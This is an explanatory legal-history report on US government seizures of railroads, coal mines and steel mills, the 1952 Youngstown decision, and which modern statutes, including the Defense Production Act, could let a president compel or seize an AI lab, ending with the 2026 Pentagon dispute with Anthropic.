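Government possession had kept the trains running during the war but had not brought the owners and the union any closer to agreement. When the owners got the line back, service stopped in what Willcox and Landis call a virtual lockout. The government did not step in again, so a grain company and others who depended on the railroad went to court. In 1946 a federal judge held that he could appoint a receiver to run it for the public. An appeals court reversed that decision but allowed an order requiring the railroad to maintain service. With one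 judge dissenting, it also held that the railroad could get an injunction against strikers who interfered, despite the Norris–LaGuardia Act.

### Short national seizures

When the government returned the railroads in 1920, a legal clause preserved its 1916 power to seize them. Roosevelt used that power to take the national railroads in December 1943, after the procedures of the Railway Labor Act had failed to settle a wage dispute. He returned them on January 18, 1944, after the unions accepted his compromise.

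In May 1946 eighteen of the twenty railroad unions accepted a raise of $1.28 a day. The locomotive engineers and the trainmen held out for changes in work rules. Truman seized the railroads on May 17, a day before their strike was due, and won a five-day postponement, but on May 23 they stopped the trains anyway. Two days later he asked Congress for power to draft strikers in seized industries into the Army. The two unions signed while he was still speaking, on the terms the others had accepted. The government returned the railroads to their owners the next day.

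The threat of the draft, more than government possession, ended the strike. Brinley thinks it also pushed the coal miners to settle four days later. The Senate blocked the proposal to draft strikers, which the conservative Republican Robert Taft and others opposed. Truman's success is therefore weak evidence of what a president could achieve with seizure alone.

Truman took possession of the railroads again on May 10, 1948, under the 1916 power, which applied only "in time of war". The fighting had ended almost three years earlier, but the United States was still legally at war because it had not yet signed its peace treaties.

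The 1948 seizure changed little for the railroad companies. Their managers stayed in charge, and the companies kept paying dividends and interest. But the unions lost the right to strike, because Judge Goldsborough, who had fined Lewis, ruled that the workers were now government employees. Union leaders demanded that the government also take the railroads' revenue and bargain with the unions, as Krug had with the miners. The government refused and left the unions and companies to negotiate. They reached an agreement after 60 days.

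### Twenty-one months of Army control

In August 1950, two months after war began in Korea, Truman used the 1916 power to seize the railroads again. The Army held them from August 27, 1950, until May 23, 1952, when a wage agreement ended government control. This was the longest national railroad seizure since the one that ended in 1920.

Willcox and Landis had warned after the 1948 seizure that an owner who kept the profits might be in no hurry to take a business back. They quoted a 1947 decision by Virginia's highest court about a ferry that the state had seized during a strike. The ferry company wanted the profits, but the court gave it only a fair rent, reasoning that if the company could collect the profits without any of the risks, its willingness to resume operation "might not arrive on winged feet". This incentive may explain part of the delay in 1950–52 if the Army left profits with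 the companies, as it had in 1948. The unions would have lost their strongest means of forcing a settlement.

The formalities of ending a seizure took no time. An official published a notice that possession was no longer necessary, and the company signed a release of claims against the government. What varied was how long the two sides took to agree, and whether the government had to leave if they did not:

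| Seizure | Time held | Position when control ended |
|---|---|---|
| Toledo, Peoria & Western | Most of the war | No settlement |
| Coal, 1943–44 | Nearly 14 months, with a gap | Contract approved a month earlier |
| Railroads, 1943–44 | A few weeks | Wage compromise accepted |
| Railroads, 1946 | 9 days | Contract signed the day before |
| Soft coal, 1946–47 | 405 days | No contract; the power had expired |
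| Railroads, 1948 | 60 days | Wage agreement |
| Railroads, 1950–52 | 635 days | Wage agreement |

After thirteen months of government possession, the soft-coal owners and miners still had no contract, but they signed one within days after a legal deadline forced the government to give up the mines. The 1916 law used to seize the railroads in 1950 set no deadline, so the Army could hold them for as long as the wage dispute and the legal state of war lasted. The Army still held the railroads in April 1952, when Truman seized the steel mills without citing any statute.

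## The steel seizure and the Supreme Court, 1952

The steel seizure of April 1952 was the only major seizure of the two world wars and the Korean War that ended because a court ruled against it. President Truman took most of the country's steel mills without relying on any act of Congress, just as Roosevelt had taken the aircraft plant at Inglewood in 1941. The owners went to court the same night. Fifty-five days after the seizure began, the Supreme Court ruled for them, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

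### A raise, a price and a strike date

The steel companies' contracts with the United Steelworkers ran out at the end of 1951. The union wanted a substantial raise, extra pay for weekend work and a union shop, which would require every worker to join the union. The companies would not talk about wages until they knew what they could charge for steel. During the Korean War one federal agency, the Wage Stabilization Board, limited raises and another, the Office of Price Stabilization, limited prices, so the companies could end up with a higher wage bill and no price increase to cover it.

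On December 22 Truman sent the dispute to the wage board, and the union agreed to keep working without a contract in the meantime. On March 20, 1952, the board recommended a raise of 12.5 cents an hour from January 1, two later raises of 2.5 cents each, better benefits and the union shop. All of its industry members voted against the recommendations. The most common estimate of the full cost was 26 cents an hour.

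The union accepted these terms. The companies said they would need another $12 a ton to pay for them. Charles E. Wilson, who directed defense mobilization, wanted to allow a large price increase and resigned on March 27 when Truman would not support him. In early April the companies made their first offer, 14.4 cents an hour for wages and benefits together, provided they got the largest price increase the law permitted. On April 3 the head of the price office secretly offered them $4.50 a ton, and they asked for at least $5.50. The talks collapsed with the government and the companies about a dollar a ton apart, and on April 4 the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9.

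### The laws Truman passed over

Justice Tom Clark, who had been Truman's attorney general, later listed three laws that Congress had written for this kind of trouble.

| Law | What it allowed | Use in the steel dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 | A court order delaying a strike for up to 80 days | None |
| Defense Production Act of 1950 | Mediation, and the taking of property through condemnation proceedings | Mediation by the wage board; no condemnation |
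| Selective Service Act of 1948 | Seizure of a plant that refused or failed to fill a government order | None before the seizure |

Under the Taft–Hartley Act, the president appointed a board of inquiry. Once it had reported, the attorney general could ask a federal court to forbid the strike. If the court agreed, the workers had to stay on the job for 60 days while bargaining continued, and for another 20 days while they voted on the employers' last offer. After that they could strike, and the president had to report to Congress and recommend what to do next.

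Truman, who had vetoed the Taft-Hartley Act, thought it unfair to use it against workers who had already stayed on the job for 99 days without a contract. He also blamed the companies for the deadlock, and an injunction would have restrained only the union.

The government avoided the two remaining laws for other reasons. Its lawyers told the courts that condemnation under the Defense Production Act was "much too cumbersome" for the crisis. The Selective Service Act did not mention strikes, and the government had not been ordering steel directly from the mills, so it had no unfilled orders to cite. Most of Truman's advisers preferred to rely on his constitutional powers.

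### Executive Order 10340

Truman announced the seizure on television and radio at 10:30 p.m. on April 8. In Executive Order 10340, he invoked the Constitution, the laws in general and his position as commander in chief. He stated that American troops were fighting in Korea, that nearly all their weapons required steel, and that a stoppage would put the troops in greater danger.

The secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, took possession of the steel mills and made each company's president its operating manager for the United States. The companies still collected and spent money in their own names, and they could keep paying dividends and interest unless Sawyer told them to stop. He could also set wages and working conditions, which worried the companies. The union called off the strike at once.

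Section 6 of the order required Sawyer to return a mill once holding it was no longer "necessary or expedient in the interest of national defense" and he had reason to think that it would keep running effectively. In practice the second condition meant a labor settlement. Both conditions were left to Sawyer's judgment, and Truman set no deadline. The 60-day rule of 1943 would probably have returned the mills to their owners by early June, since they had never stopped producing.

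Truman reported to Congress the next morning. He called government operation of the mills "thoroughly distasteful" and said he wanted it to end as soon as possible. He wrote that Congress could give the companies the price they wanted, make the men work without a contract or let the mills close. It could also write rules for running the mills. If it did none of these, he would keep the mills operating and try to bring about a settlement. He wrote again on April 21 to say that Congress could reject his action.

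Some members of Congress called for Truman's impeachment, and others introduced bills to cut off money for running the mills, but Congress passed nothing. Truman treated the seizure as valid unless Congress rejected it. This favored him, because a bill ordering the return of the mills would have needed either his signature or two-thirds of both chambers. He had promised to abide by Congress's decision, but the promise was not legally binding.

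### Eight weeks in court

Twenty-seven minutes after Truman finished speaking, lawyers for Republic Steel and Youngstown Sheet & Tube were at Judge Walter Bastian's door in Washington. Bastian would not act without hearing the government. On April 9 another judge, Alexander Holtzoff, refused to issue a temporary order blocking the seizure. Bastian then withdrew because he owned thirty shares in a steel company, and the case went to Judge David Pine.

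Pine heard the case on April 24 and 25. Most of the companies' lawyers had come to argue about the harm to their clients' business, and they struggled when he asked about the president's constitutional power. Pine asked the government's lawyer, Holmes Baldridge, whether the government believed that the Constitution limited Congress and the courts but not the executive, and Baldridge said yes. Newspapers and members of Congress attacked the claim, and Truman had to disown it.

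On April 29 Pine ruled the seizure illegal, and the next day he issued an injunction against it. He accepted that a national steel strike could do great damage. According to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, he thought the public would suffer more if a timid court gave any support to a claim of "unlimited and unrestrained Executive power".

The steelworkers went on strike on April 30. The same day, the federal appeals court in Washington suspended Pine's injunction by 5 votes to 4, which left the government in possession of the mills. The suspension would lapse on the afternoon of May 2 unless someone asked the Supreme Court to take the case by then. Both sides did so that morning, the companies first. Truman had persuaded the union's president, Philip Murray, to send the strikers back to work.

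The Supreme Court took the case on May 3, before the appeals court had ruled on whether the seizure was legal. It also forbade the government to change wages or working conditions while the case was pending. Murray and the companies' negotiators, meeting at the White House that day, had reached a tentative agreement. The companies backed out when they heard the news, because Truman could no longer threaten to impose a raise on them.

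The justices heard five hours of argument on May 12 and 13. John W. Davis, who had defended presidential power as Woodrow Wilson's solicitor general, spoke for the steel companies. The Steelworkers supported the seizure, but the railroad unions, whose members were then working on railroads in the Army's possession, sided with the steel companies. When Solicitor General Philip Perlman told the justices that the country was at war, Justices Jackson and Frankfurter replied that Congress had not declared war.

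The Court announced its decision at noon on June 2. The government returned the mills that afternoon, and within hours the steelworkers were on strike again.

### Fifty-three days without steel

The seizure had kept the mills open for eight weeks without settling the dispute, and about 560,000 workers now walked out. Factories that depended on steel began laying people off within two days. By June 17, plants making tanks, trucks and mortar shells had closed or cut their shifts. Both houses of Congress passed resolutions urging Truman to use the Taft–Hartley Act, but he still refused.

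Truman prepared a second seizure instead. On June 12 the government began ordering steel directly from the mills, so that it could take them under the Selective Service Act when they failed to deliver. By July 19 the *New York Times* expected him to seize the mills within a week. Smaller companies were starting to sign contracts with the union, which put pressure on the six largest.

On July 22 the Army closed its largest shell-making plant for lack of steel. Two days later Truman called Murray and Benjamin Fairless, the president of U.S. Steel, to the White House and told them to settle. They agreed that afternoon. The workers won a raise of 16 cents an hour, another 6 cents in benefits, and a weaker form of the union shop, in which new employees had to join but could resign between their fifteenth and thirtieth days. The price office let the companies charge $5.60 more a ton, ten cents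 above the minimum they had asked for on April 3.

The union therefore won roughly what the wage board had recommended in March, and the companies won the price they wanted in April. Before they settled, the country lost more than 19 million tons of steel, about 90 percent of two months' production. The soft-coal owners had signed within days of getting their mines back in 1947, but the steel companies had less reason to hurry, since they had just defeated the president in court.

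### Black's rule

Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Supreme Court held that the president's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The government conceded that it had not met the conditions of the two laws that allowed it to take property. Congress had also considered and rejected a general power of seizure when it wrote the Taft–Hartley Act in 1947.

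Since no statute authorized the seizure, any authority for it had to come from the Constitution. Black accepted that military commanders have broad powers in a theater of war, but he held that these powers did not allow Truman to seize private property at home to keep labor disputes from stopping production. Truman also could not rely on his duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, because he was not executing any law. Black pointed out that the order was written like a statute. It gave the reasons for a policy, set out the policy as a rule, and authorized an official to make further rules to carry it out. Only Congress could make law in this way. Even if earlier presidents had seized businesses without Congress's permission, Congress had not lost its power.

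Four justices joined this opinion, though each of them also wrote separately. Clark agreed with the result but not with Black's reasoning.

### Frankfurter's count of earlier seizures

Justice Felix Frankfurter doubted that the line between making and executing law was as sharp as Black suggested. He thought that a long, unbroken practice by presidents, known to Congress and never challenged, could help show what the Constitution allowed. He therefore had to determine whether presidents had such a practice of seizing industry.

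Justice Frankfurter found that Congress had specifically provided for seizures at least sixteen times since 1916, always with limits on their purpose, duration or method. Wilson had cited a statute for all eleven of his seizures of industrial plants. Roosevelt made twelve seizures before Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act in June 1943. Existing laws covered three of those, and six more came after Congress had declared war. Frankfurter considered only the remaining three, all made between June and December 1941, comparable to the steel seizure.

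Frankfurter compared these three seizures with *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915), in which the Court had let President Taft withdraw public oil land from sale although a statute had opened it to buyers. Presidents had withdrawn land in this way 252 times over eighty years. Frankfurter concluded that three seizures in six months did not establish a comparable practice.

Frankfurter also gave great weight to what Congress had done in 1947. The House had voted down a seizure amendment by more than three to one, and Senator Robert Taft had explained that Congress would pass an emergency law if a particular strike required one. Frankfurter read this history as an instruction to the president not to seize plants and to ask Congress for the power if he wanted it. He thought the instruction was as binding as if Congress had written it into the statute.

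A rejected proposal is usually weak evidence of what Congress wants, because members vote against bills for many reasons. The evidence was unusually strong in this case because the Senate committee and its chairman had said in advance what a president should do if the 80 days ran out, and that did not include seizing the industry on his own authority.

### Who has to pay

Justice William O. Douglas reasoned that the government must pay for any plant it holds, even briefly. Because only Congress can raise and spend the money, he concluded that only Congress could authorize a seizure, whether before or after the president acted. He warned that the power Truman was using to help workers win a raise could let another president hold wages down and break unions.

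His argument from payment would apply to almost any seizure that no statute authorized, and it fits poorly with an older case that the dissenters cited. In *United States v. Russell* (1872), the Court had upheld compensation for the owner of three river steamers that Army officers had seized out of military necessity during the Civil War, although no statute had authorized those particular takings.

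### Jackson's three categories

Justice Robert Jackson wrote the opinion that later courts have used most. He argued that a president's power is not a fixed quantity but depends on what Congress has done, and he sorted the possibilities into three:

- The president acts with the express or implied approval of Congress. His power is then at its greatest, because he has his own authority and whatever Congress can give him.
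- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president must rely on his own authority, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where both branches may have a claim. Events are likely to matter more than legal theory.
- The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. He keeps only those powers that Congress cannot touch, and a court can uphold him only by ruling that Congress has no say in the matter.

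Congress had authorized the Army's possession of the railroads in the law of 1916, but Truman's lawyers admitted that it had not authorized the steel seizure. Jackson found that Congress had not been silent either, because it had already laid down procedures for dealing with companies that failed to fill orders, for condemning property, and for strikes that threatened the economy. Truman's method was inconsistent with all of them. To uphold him, the Court would have had to say that Congress could not control the seizure of strike-bound industries.

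Jackson also responded to an argument he had once made himself. As attorney general in 1941, he had defended the seizure at Inglewood by arguing that a commander in chief should not let his forces become paralyzed for lack of supplies. The dissenters quoted that defense at length. Jackson replied that the earlier case was too different to count as a precedent, and that a judge should not treat a lawyer's press statements as authority, even if the judge had been that lawyer.

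Jackson was most alarmed by the argument that Truman had gained power over the mills by sending troops to Korea. It would let a president enlarge his control of the country by starting a military venture abroad, without asking Congress about either. In Germany between the wars, presidents suspended individual rights more than 250 times in thirteen years under an emergency clause in the constitution. Jackson preferred the American practice, in which Congress passes emergency powers in advance for the president to use, so people can read the law and learn its limits. Under Truman's theory of the seizure, nobody knew what the government could do with the mills, what it owed the owners, or "on what contingency it would end".

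### Burton and Clark

Justices Harold Burton and Clark decided the case on the statutes. Burton thought Taft–Hartley was written for almost exactly this kind of emergency, a strike affecting an entire industry that would "imperil the national health or safety". Truman had sent the dispute to the wage board instead. Burton did not need to decide whether that was an adequate substitute, because neither procedure allowed the government to seize the mills. He left open what a president might do if the country faced invasion or an imminent attack.

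Clark went further in the president's favor. He believed that the Constitution gives a president extensive authority in a grave national emergency, but he thought that the president must follow any procedure Congress has laid down for the crisis. He relied on *Little v. Barreme* (1804), in which the Court held that the president could not order the Navy to seize American ships coming from French ports when Congress had authorized it to seize only those sailing to them.

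Clark noted that the 1948 law covered any producer that "refuses or fails" to fill a government order, while the seizure laws of 1916 and 1940 had covered only refusals. A mill shut by a strike would fail to fill its orders even if its owners wanted to fill them. Ten days after Clark's opinion came out, the government started placing the orders that the 1948 law required before a seizure.

### The dissent

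Chief Justice Fred Vinson, joined by Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton, began his dissent with the emergency. The companies had not challenged the government's evidence. Secretary of Defense Robert Lovett had sworn that a stoppage would immediately curtail weapons production. The military was using 84 percent of some alloy steels. Another 35 percent of a different type of steel became ammunition, and 80 percent of that ammunition was going to Korea.

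Vinson denied that Truman had made a law. A strike would have wrecked Congress's program to arm the military, and paying the companies' price would have damaged its program to control prices. Truman had seized the mills to save both programs until Congress could decide what to do. Vinson compared this with a court order that keeps things as they are while a case is pending. He thought the majority had reduced the president to a "messenger-boy" who could only write to Congress and wait.

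Vinson also read the history differently from Frankfurter. Lincoln had seized the railroad and telegraph lines around Washington without a statute, and Congress had later confirmed the power. When Congress passed its own seizure law in 1943, its sponsors said they were supporting the president, not giving him a power he lacked. Frankfurter answered that Lincoln had acted where the fighting had already cut off troops from the capital.

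Vinson had a good reply to the Taft–Hartley argument. Congress had renewed the Defense Production Act in 1951 knowing that the wage board was handling disputes, and the board had delayed the strike for longer than an injunction could have. It was therefore hard to say that Truman had ignored what Congress wanted before April 8, but that did not authorize him to seize the mills.

The strike of June and July offers some evidence of how much damage a strike would have done while Congress was deciding. Defense plants cut back within about two weeks, and the Army's main shell plant closed after seven weeks. Lovett was therefore right that a long strike would hurt the war effort, but Congress would have had some days or weeks to act. The comparison is not exact, because the mills had produced steel for eight more weeks before the June strike, and their customers may have built up stocks.

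### What the Court left undecided

Black's opinion reads like a general ban on seizure without a statute, but the separate opinions are narrower. Fisher, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube CO. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)*, a short account of the case, points out that only Black and Douglas insisted on specific authority in the Constitution or a statute. The justices' positions on the general question were further apart than the 6–3 vote suggests:

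| Justices | Could a president seize industry without a statute? | Main reason for the vote on steel |
|---|---|---|
| Black | No | The order made law, which only Congress can do |
| Douglas | Only if Congress approved it afterward | Congress alone can pay the owners |
| Frankfurter | Left open | Congress had withheld the power in 1947 |
| Jackson | Possibly, where Congress has been silent | Congress had chosen other methods |
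| Burton | Left open for invasion or threatened attack | Congress had reserved the decision for itself |
| Clark | Yes, in a grave emergency with no procedure from Congress | Congress had provided three procedures |
| Vinson, Reed, Minton | Yes, at least until Congress could act | The emergency was real and the seizure temporary |

Four justices, Clark and the three dissenters, accepted that a president could seize a business on his own authority in some emergencies, and three others did not rule it out. A president facing an emergency for which Congress had written no rules would therefore have had a reasonable chance of persuading the same Court.

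Frankfurter did not decide whether the President could have seized the mills for a short, explicitly temporary period that ended automatically unless Congress approved it. Truman's seizure was instead to continue unless Congress objected, so inaction by Congress would not return the mills to their owners.

The Court also left the government's statutory powers intact. Black wrote that Congress could undoubtedly authorize the taking of private property and make rules for settling labor disputes. Jackson wrote that a seizure under an act of Congress would have "the strongest of presumptions" in its favor, and that anyone challenging it would carry a heavy burden. The Army's control of the railroads, which rested on a statute and had ended ten days before the decision, would therefore have been much harder to challenge. The justices did not decide whether Roosevelt's 1941 seizures had been lawful.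 They also did not decide what presidents could do in a declared war, because the government had not relied on one.

The Court also did not decide what the government owed the companies for the fifty-five days of the seizure. Perlman had argued that Pine should not have issued an injunction because the owners could sue for money later. Black was not sure they could. Earlier cases suggested that when an official takes property without legal authority, the owner may have no claim against the government, since the government itself never lawfully took anything. Black also thought the harm to a running business would be hard to measure. An owner who thinks a seizure is illegal may therefore need a court order returning the property.

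### Why this case reached a ruling

The Montgomery Ward case became moot in 1945, when the government returned the stores before the Supreme Court could hear it. Truman could have ended the steel case the same way by returning the mills before the Court ruled on June 2. But the union had promised to strike if it did not get a contract, so returning them would have brought on the stoppage he had seized them to prevent. The War Department had been eager to leave Montgomery Ward once Japan surrendered, but in May 1952 the fighting in Korea continued.

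The companies and the union came close to a settlement on May 3, but the Court's order on wages helped to prevent it. If they had signed that afternoon, Sawyer would have had no reason to keep the mills, the case would have ended, and the most important American ruling on seizure would probably not exist.

The case moved quickly in large part because of who the parties were. The companies could afford to sue within the hour, and they were the plaintiffs, whereas in Chicago the government had sued Ward and could choose the timing. Pine had based his decision on the Constitution alone, so there were few facts to argue about on appeal. The appeals court gave both sides two days to apply to the Supreme Court, and the justices ruled twenty days after the argument ended.

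### Its later force

Later courts have mostly used Jackson's categories instead of Black's rule. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the agreement that had freed American hostages in Iran, including an order suspending Americans' lawsuits against that country. No statute specifically allowed the suspension, but Justice William Rehnquist, who had been Jackson's law clerk in 1952, found that Congress had long accepted such settlements. This finding brought back Frankfurter's question about what Congress had tolerated in the past. Rehnquist also described the three categories as points on a spectrum, which made them more flexible.

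The Court has also upheld a president who acted against a statute. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), it ruled that Congress could not make the State Department list Israel as the birthplace of Americans born in Jerusalem, because only the president can recognize foreign governments. That ruling does little to justify a president's taking over a domestic business, where Congress clearly has a say.

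The largest recent case on emergency powers, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), concerned the meaning of a statute. President Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" imports in a declared emergency. The Supreme Court held that regulating imports does not include taxing them. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that five justices joined Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion. According to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026), Roberts also suggested that courts should be skeptical when a president uses a claimed emergency to take over powers that belong to Congress. The three Democratic appointees joined a different part of his opinion, on the wording of the act, so the warning about emergencies probably had only three votes.

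The tariff ruling did not change the 1952 decision. The ruling affects presidents who cite a statute, because Jackson's strong presumption helps them only if the statute covers what they did. A general emergency law that never mentions seizing a company would now be a riskier basis for a seizure.

The tariff case also moved much more slowly. The justices heard it on November 5, 2025, and decided it 107 days later, on February 20, 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, the lower courts had put their rulings against the tariffs on hold, so the government kept collecting them until the case ended. In 1952 the appeals court also put the ruling against Sawyer on hold, but for only a month. An owner who sued over a seizure today could win in every court and still spend most of a year under government control.

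## Which powers could reach an AI lab, 1953–2026

After the steel ruling of 1952, a president who wanted to run a private company was on much safer legal ground if a statute authorized it. Congress was already letting some of those statutes lapse. The War Labor Disputes Act had expired in 1947, and four of the seven original titles of the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lapsed in 1953. One was Title II, which let the president requisition equipment and materials that defense urgently needed, and go to court to condemn plants and land. The others covered wages and prices, labor disputes and credit.

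Congress wrote most of the surviving laws with munitions makers, railroads and radio stations in mind, and only some of those laws let the government run a business.

| Law | Trigger | What the government may do | Can it run a company? | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, Title I | President finds that an order or allocation serves the national defense | Put its orders first, require firms to accept them, allocate goods and services | No | December 11, 2026 |
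| Selective Service Act of 1948, section 18 (50 U.S.C. 3816) | Producer refuses or fails to fill a military order placed under the section | Take and operate the plant | Yes | None |
| Wartime procurement statute (Title 10, U.S. Code) | War or imminent war, and refusal of an order | Take and operate a plant that can make military supplies | Yes | None |
| Communications Act of 1934, section 706 | Proclamation of war or threat of war; for radio, any national emergency | Close, use or control communication facilities | Only those facilities | For wire facilities, six months after the war or threat ends |
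| Condemnation | Need for land for a purpose Congress has authorized | Acquire land and buildings through a court | No, only the site | None |
| National Emergencies Act of 1976 | President declares an emergency | Use powers in other laws that he names | Not by itself | One year, unless he renews it |

### The laws that allow operation

Section 18 is the surviving law most like the seizure powers of the 1940s. Truman was preparing to use it when the steel strike ended in July 1952. The president places an order for articles or materials that Congress has authorized the government to buy for the armed forces, and tells the company that he is using section 18. The company must put that order ahead of its other work and fill it on time. If it refuses or fails, the president can take immediate possession of its plant, mine or other facility and have a government agency operate it. The government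 owes fair compensation for the goods and rent for the plant. Congress let the power to draft men expire in 1973, but section 18 has no expiry date.

An AI lab could argue that section 18 does not fit its business, because the section covers "articles or materials", whereas the DPA also covers services, and a lab mostly sells access to a model on remote computers. The government could reply that a copy of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is an article the lab can deliver. But the section allows operation only to produce what the government requires, which would hardly cover a chatbot service for the public. A lab that rents its computers from a cloud company also owns little plant to seize, so the government might need a separate order to the cloud company.

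The wartime procurement statute descends from the 1916 law that the War Department used against the Federal Enameling plant in 1918. It works much like section 18 but applies only in time of war or when war is imminent. In the steel case two justices pointed out that Congress had not declared war in Korea, and a company could raise the same objection over the fighting with Iran that began in 2026. The statute also covers only plants that make arms or military supplies, or that the government thinks it can readily convert to making them. The 1916 power over railroads survives in the same title, but it too applies only in wartime, and it covers only transportation systems.

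Section 706 of the Communications Act is the modern version of the power Wilson used over the telephone lines. Owners are entitled to just compensation, and those who think the award is too low can take 75 percent of it and sue for more, the same share as in 1918. A lab's customers reach its models over wires, and the act's definition of wire communication includes facilities and services "incidental to" transmission, a phrase a president might stretch to cover a data center. But training a model does not transmit a message, and the 2026 tariff ruling suggests that the Supreme Court might resist that reading. The section is better suited to cutting a lab off from the internet than to running the lab.

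The government could use condemnation to take a lab's offices or data center, permanently or for a fixed term. It can get title at once by filing a declaration and depositing its estimate of the value with the court. It would hold the building, but the staff, contracts and customers would stay with the company.

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act after finding that several old emergencies, including the one Truman declared in December 1950, had never formally ended. A president who declares an emergency must now name the laws he intends to use, and the declaration gives him power over a company only if one of those laws does. He must renew the emergency each year to keep it in force. Congress can end it by joint resolution, which he can veto.

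Neither section 18 nor the wartime procurement statute has an equivalent of the 60-day rule of 1943, so the government could keep a plant under either law with no deadline for returning it.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The DPA is the law officials actually use. Under Title I, the president can give a government order priority over other orders, require a capable company to accept and perform a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities. He cannot take possession of the company or replace its managers. A person who willfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

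Allocation is the power closest to federal operation. During the Korean War, the government used it to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories. A president might use it now to reserve part of a data center's computing power for defense, though the company would still run the machines.

*Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes the act's two other surviving titles. Title III provides loans, grants and purchase commitments to expand production. Trump has used it to support petroleum production and refining, according to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026). Title VII includes powers to demand information from businesses, block certain corporate transactions and form voluntary agreements with industry. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost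 weapons manufacturing* reported that the administration chose voluntary agreements when it wanted more munitions during the Iran war.

The Defense Production Act (DPA) was in force in early December 2026 but was due to expire on December 11. Congress has renewed its provisions at least 53 times since 1950 and let them lapse twice in the past forty years, most recently from October to November 2025. A stopgap spending law that Trump signed in early September 2026 extended them again. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* lists defense production among the authorities the law extended. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft from August, moves the DPA's end date from September 30 to December 11.

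Congress could let the act lapse again. The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) forecast either a large year-end package or another short extension, with a partial shutdown possible. A House committee has reported H.R. 7688, a longer-term bill that would renew and modernize the act. A lapse would end the priority and allocation powers, but the sections on voluntary agreements and foreign purchases of American companies would continue because they have no end date.

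### Where each power would leave a president

Justice Jackson's three categories from the steel case depend on whether Congress has approved what the president does, has said nothing, or has opposed it. Applied to an AI lab, they give different answers for each law:

- **Defense Production Act:** an order for a model the lab already sells would fall in the first category, but taking possession of the lab would probably fall in the third, because Congress let the requisition title lapse.
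- **Section 18:** a seizure would fall in the first category if the lab had refused a valid military order, and probably in the third if the president had skipped the order, as Truman did.
- **Wartime procurement statute:** a seizure would fall in the first category during a war or when one was imminent, and probably in the third at any other time.
- **Section 706:** control of communication lines after the required proclamation would fall in the first category, but control of a lab would fall in the second at best.
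- **Condemnation:** taking land or buildings for a purpose Congress had authorized would fall in the first category.
- **National Emergencies Act:** the category would depend entirely on the other law the president named.

All these laws assume that the government wants something from the company and cannot get it. A president might instead fear that a lab had lost control of one of its models. Congress has written no seizure procedure for that emergency, so he could argue that he was in the second category, where circumstances carry more weight. He might win under Justice Clark's 1952 opinion.

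### Hegseth's threat

The first serious attempt to use these laws against a frontier lab concerned the terms of a sale. In July 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The contract included Anthropic's usage policy, which the Pentagon accepted at the time. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that, within 180 days, all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use."

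Anthropic refused to allow two uses: fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24 Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to use the DPA unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

The next day the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, set out the arguments on each side. He noted that President Biden had already applied the act to AI companies once, using Title VII to make them report on training and safety tests, in an order since rescinded. Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which Rozenshtein considered an enormous escalation. Nobody disputed that the government could have its orders for Claude filled first, but there was disagreement over whether it could also make Anthropic change the product.

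The Pentagon might have demanded the existing model without the contractual restrictions. Its lawyers could then say that the product had not changed, since the weights and capabilities were the same and only the terms of sale differed. They could rely on the president's power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could answer that its restrictions were part of the service and that it sold unrestricted Claude to nobody, so the government was demanding a new product.

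Whether the act can force a company to make a new product is unsettled. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that it can. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, thinks Congress would have had to say so clearly. Commerce Department rules partly support him, because a company can normally reject an order for an item it does not supply. It can also normally reject a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. But the department can direct otherwise in both cases, so Anthropic could not safely rely on the rules.

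The Supreme Court's ruling against the emergency tariffs helped Anthropic, since the justices had just been skeptical of reading a broad power into vague words. But Congress plainly wrote the DPA to let presidents direct industry, whereas it had not plainly written the emergency law to let them impose tariffs. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation language favored the government in this version of the dispute, though he agreed with another lawyer, Charlie Bullock, that neither side was certain to win.

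A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safety restrictions would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could argue that the Defense Production Act (DPA) defines services to include the development of critical technology. Anthropic could cite the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which a magistrate judge in New York refused to allow in one case. The comparison is imperfect because the FBI relied on a procedural law, whereas the DPA is an express power to compel. A retraining order might also violate the First Amendment if choices about training count as protected speech, which the courts have not settled.

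In Rozenshtein's view, Hegseth did not need to win any of these arguments. The threat could work simply because defying a formal order risked prosecution, so the company would probably have complied under protest and asked a court to block the order temporarily. Even the harshest version of the threat would have left Anthropic's managers in charge and its own engineers doing the retraining. If the staff refused to build the model the government wanted, the government would have had to find other people to build it, as the Army did when it brought in the Murray Company to run S. A. Woods.

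### A supply-chain risk

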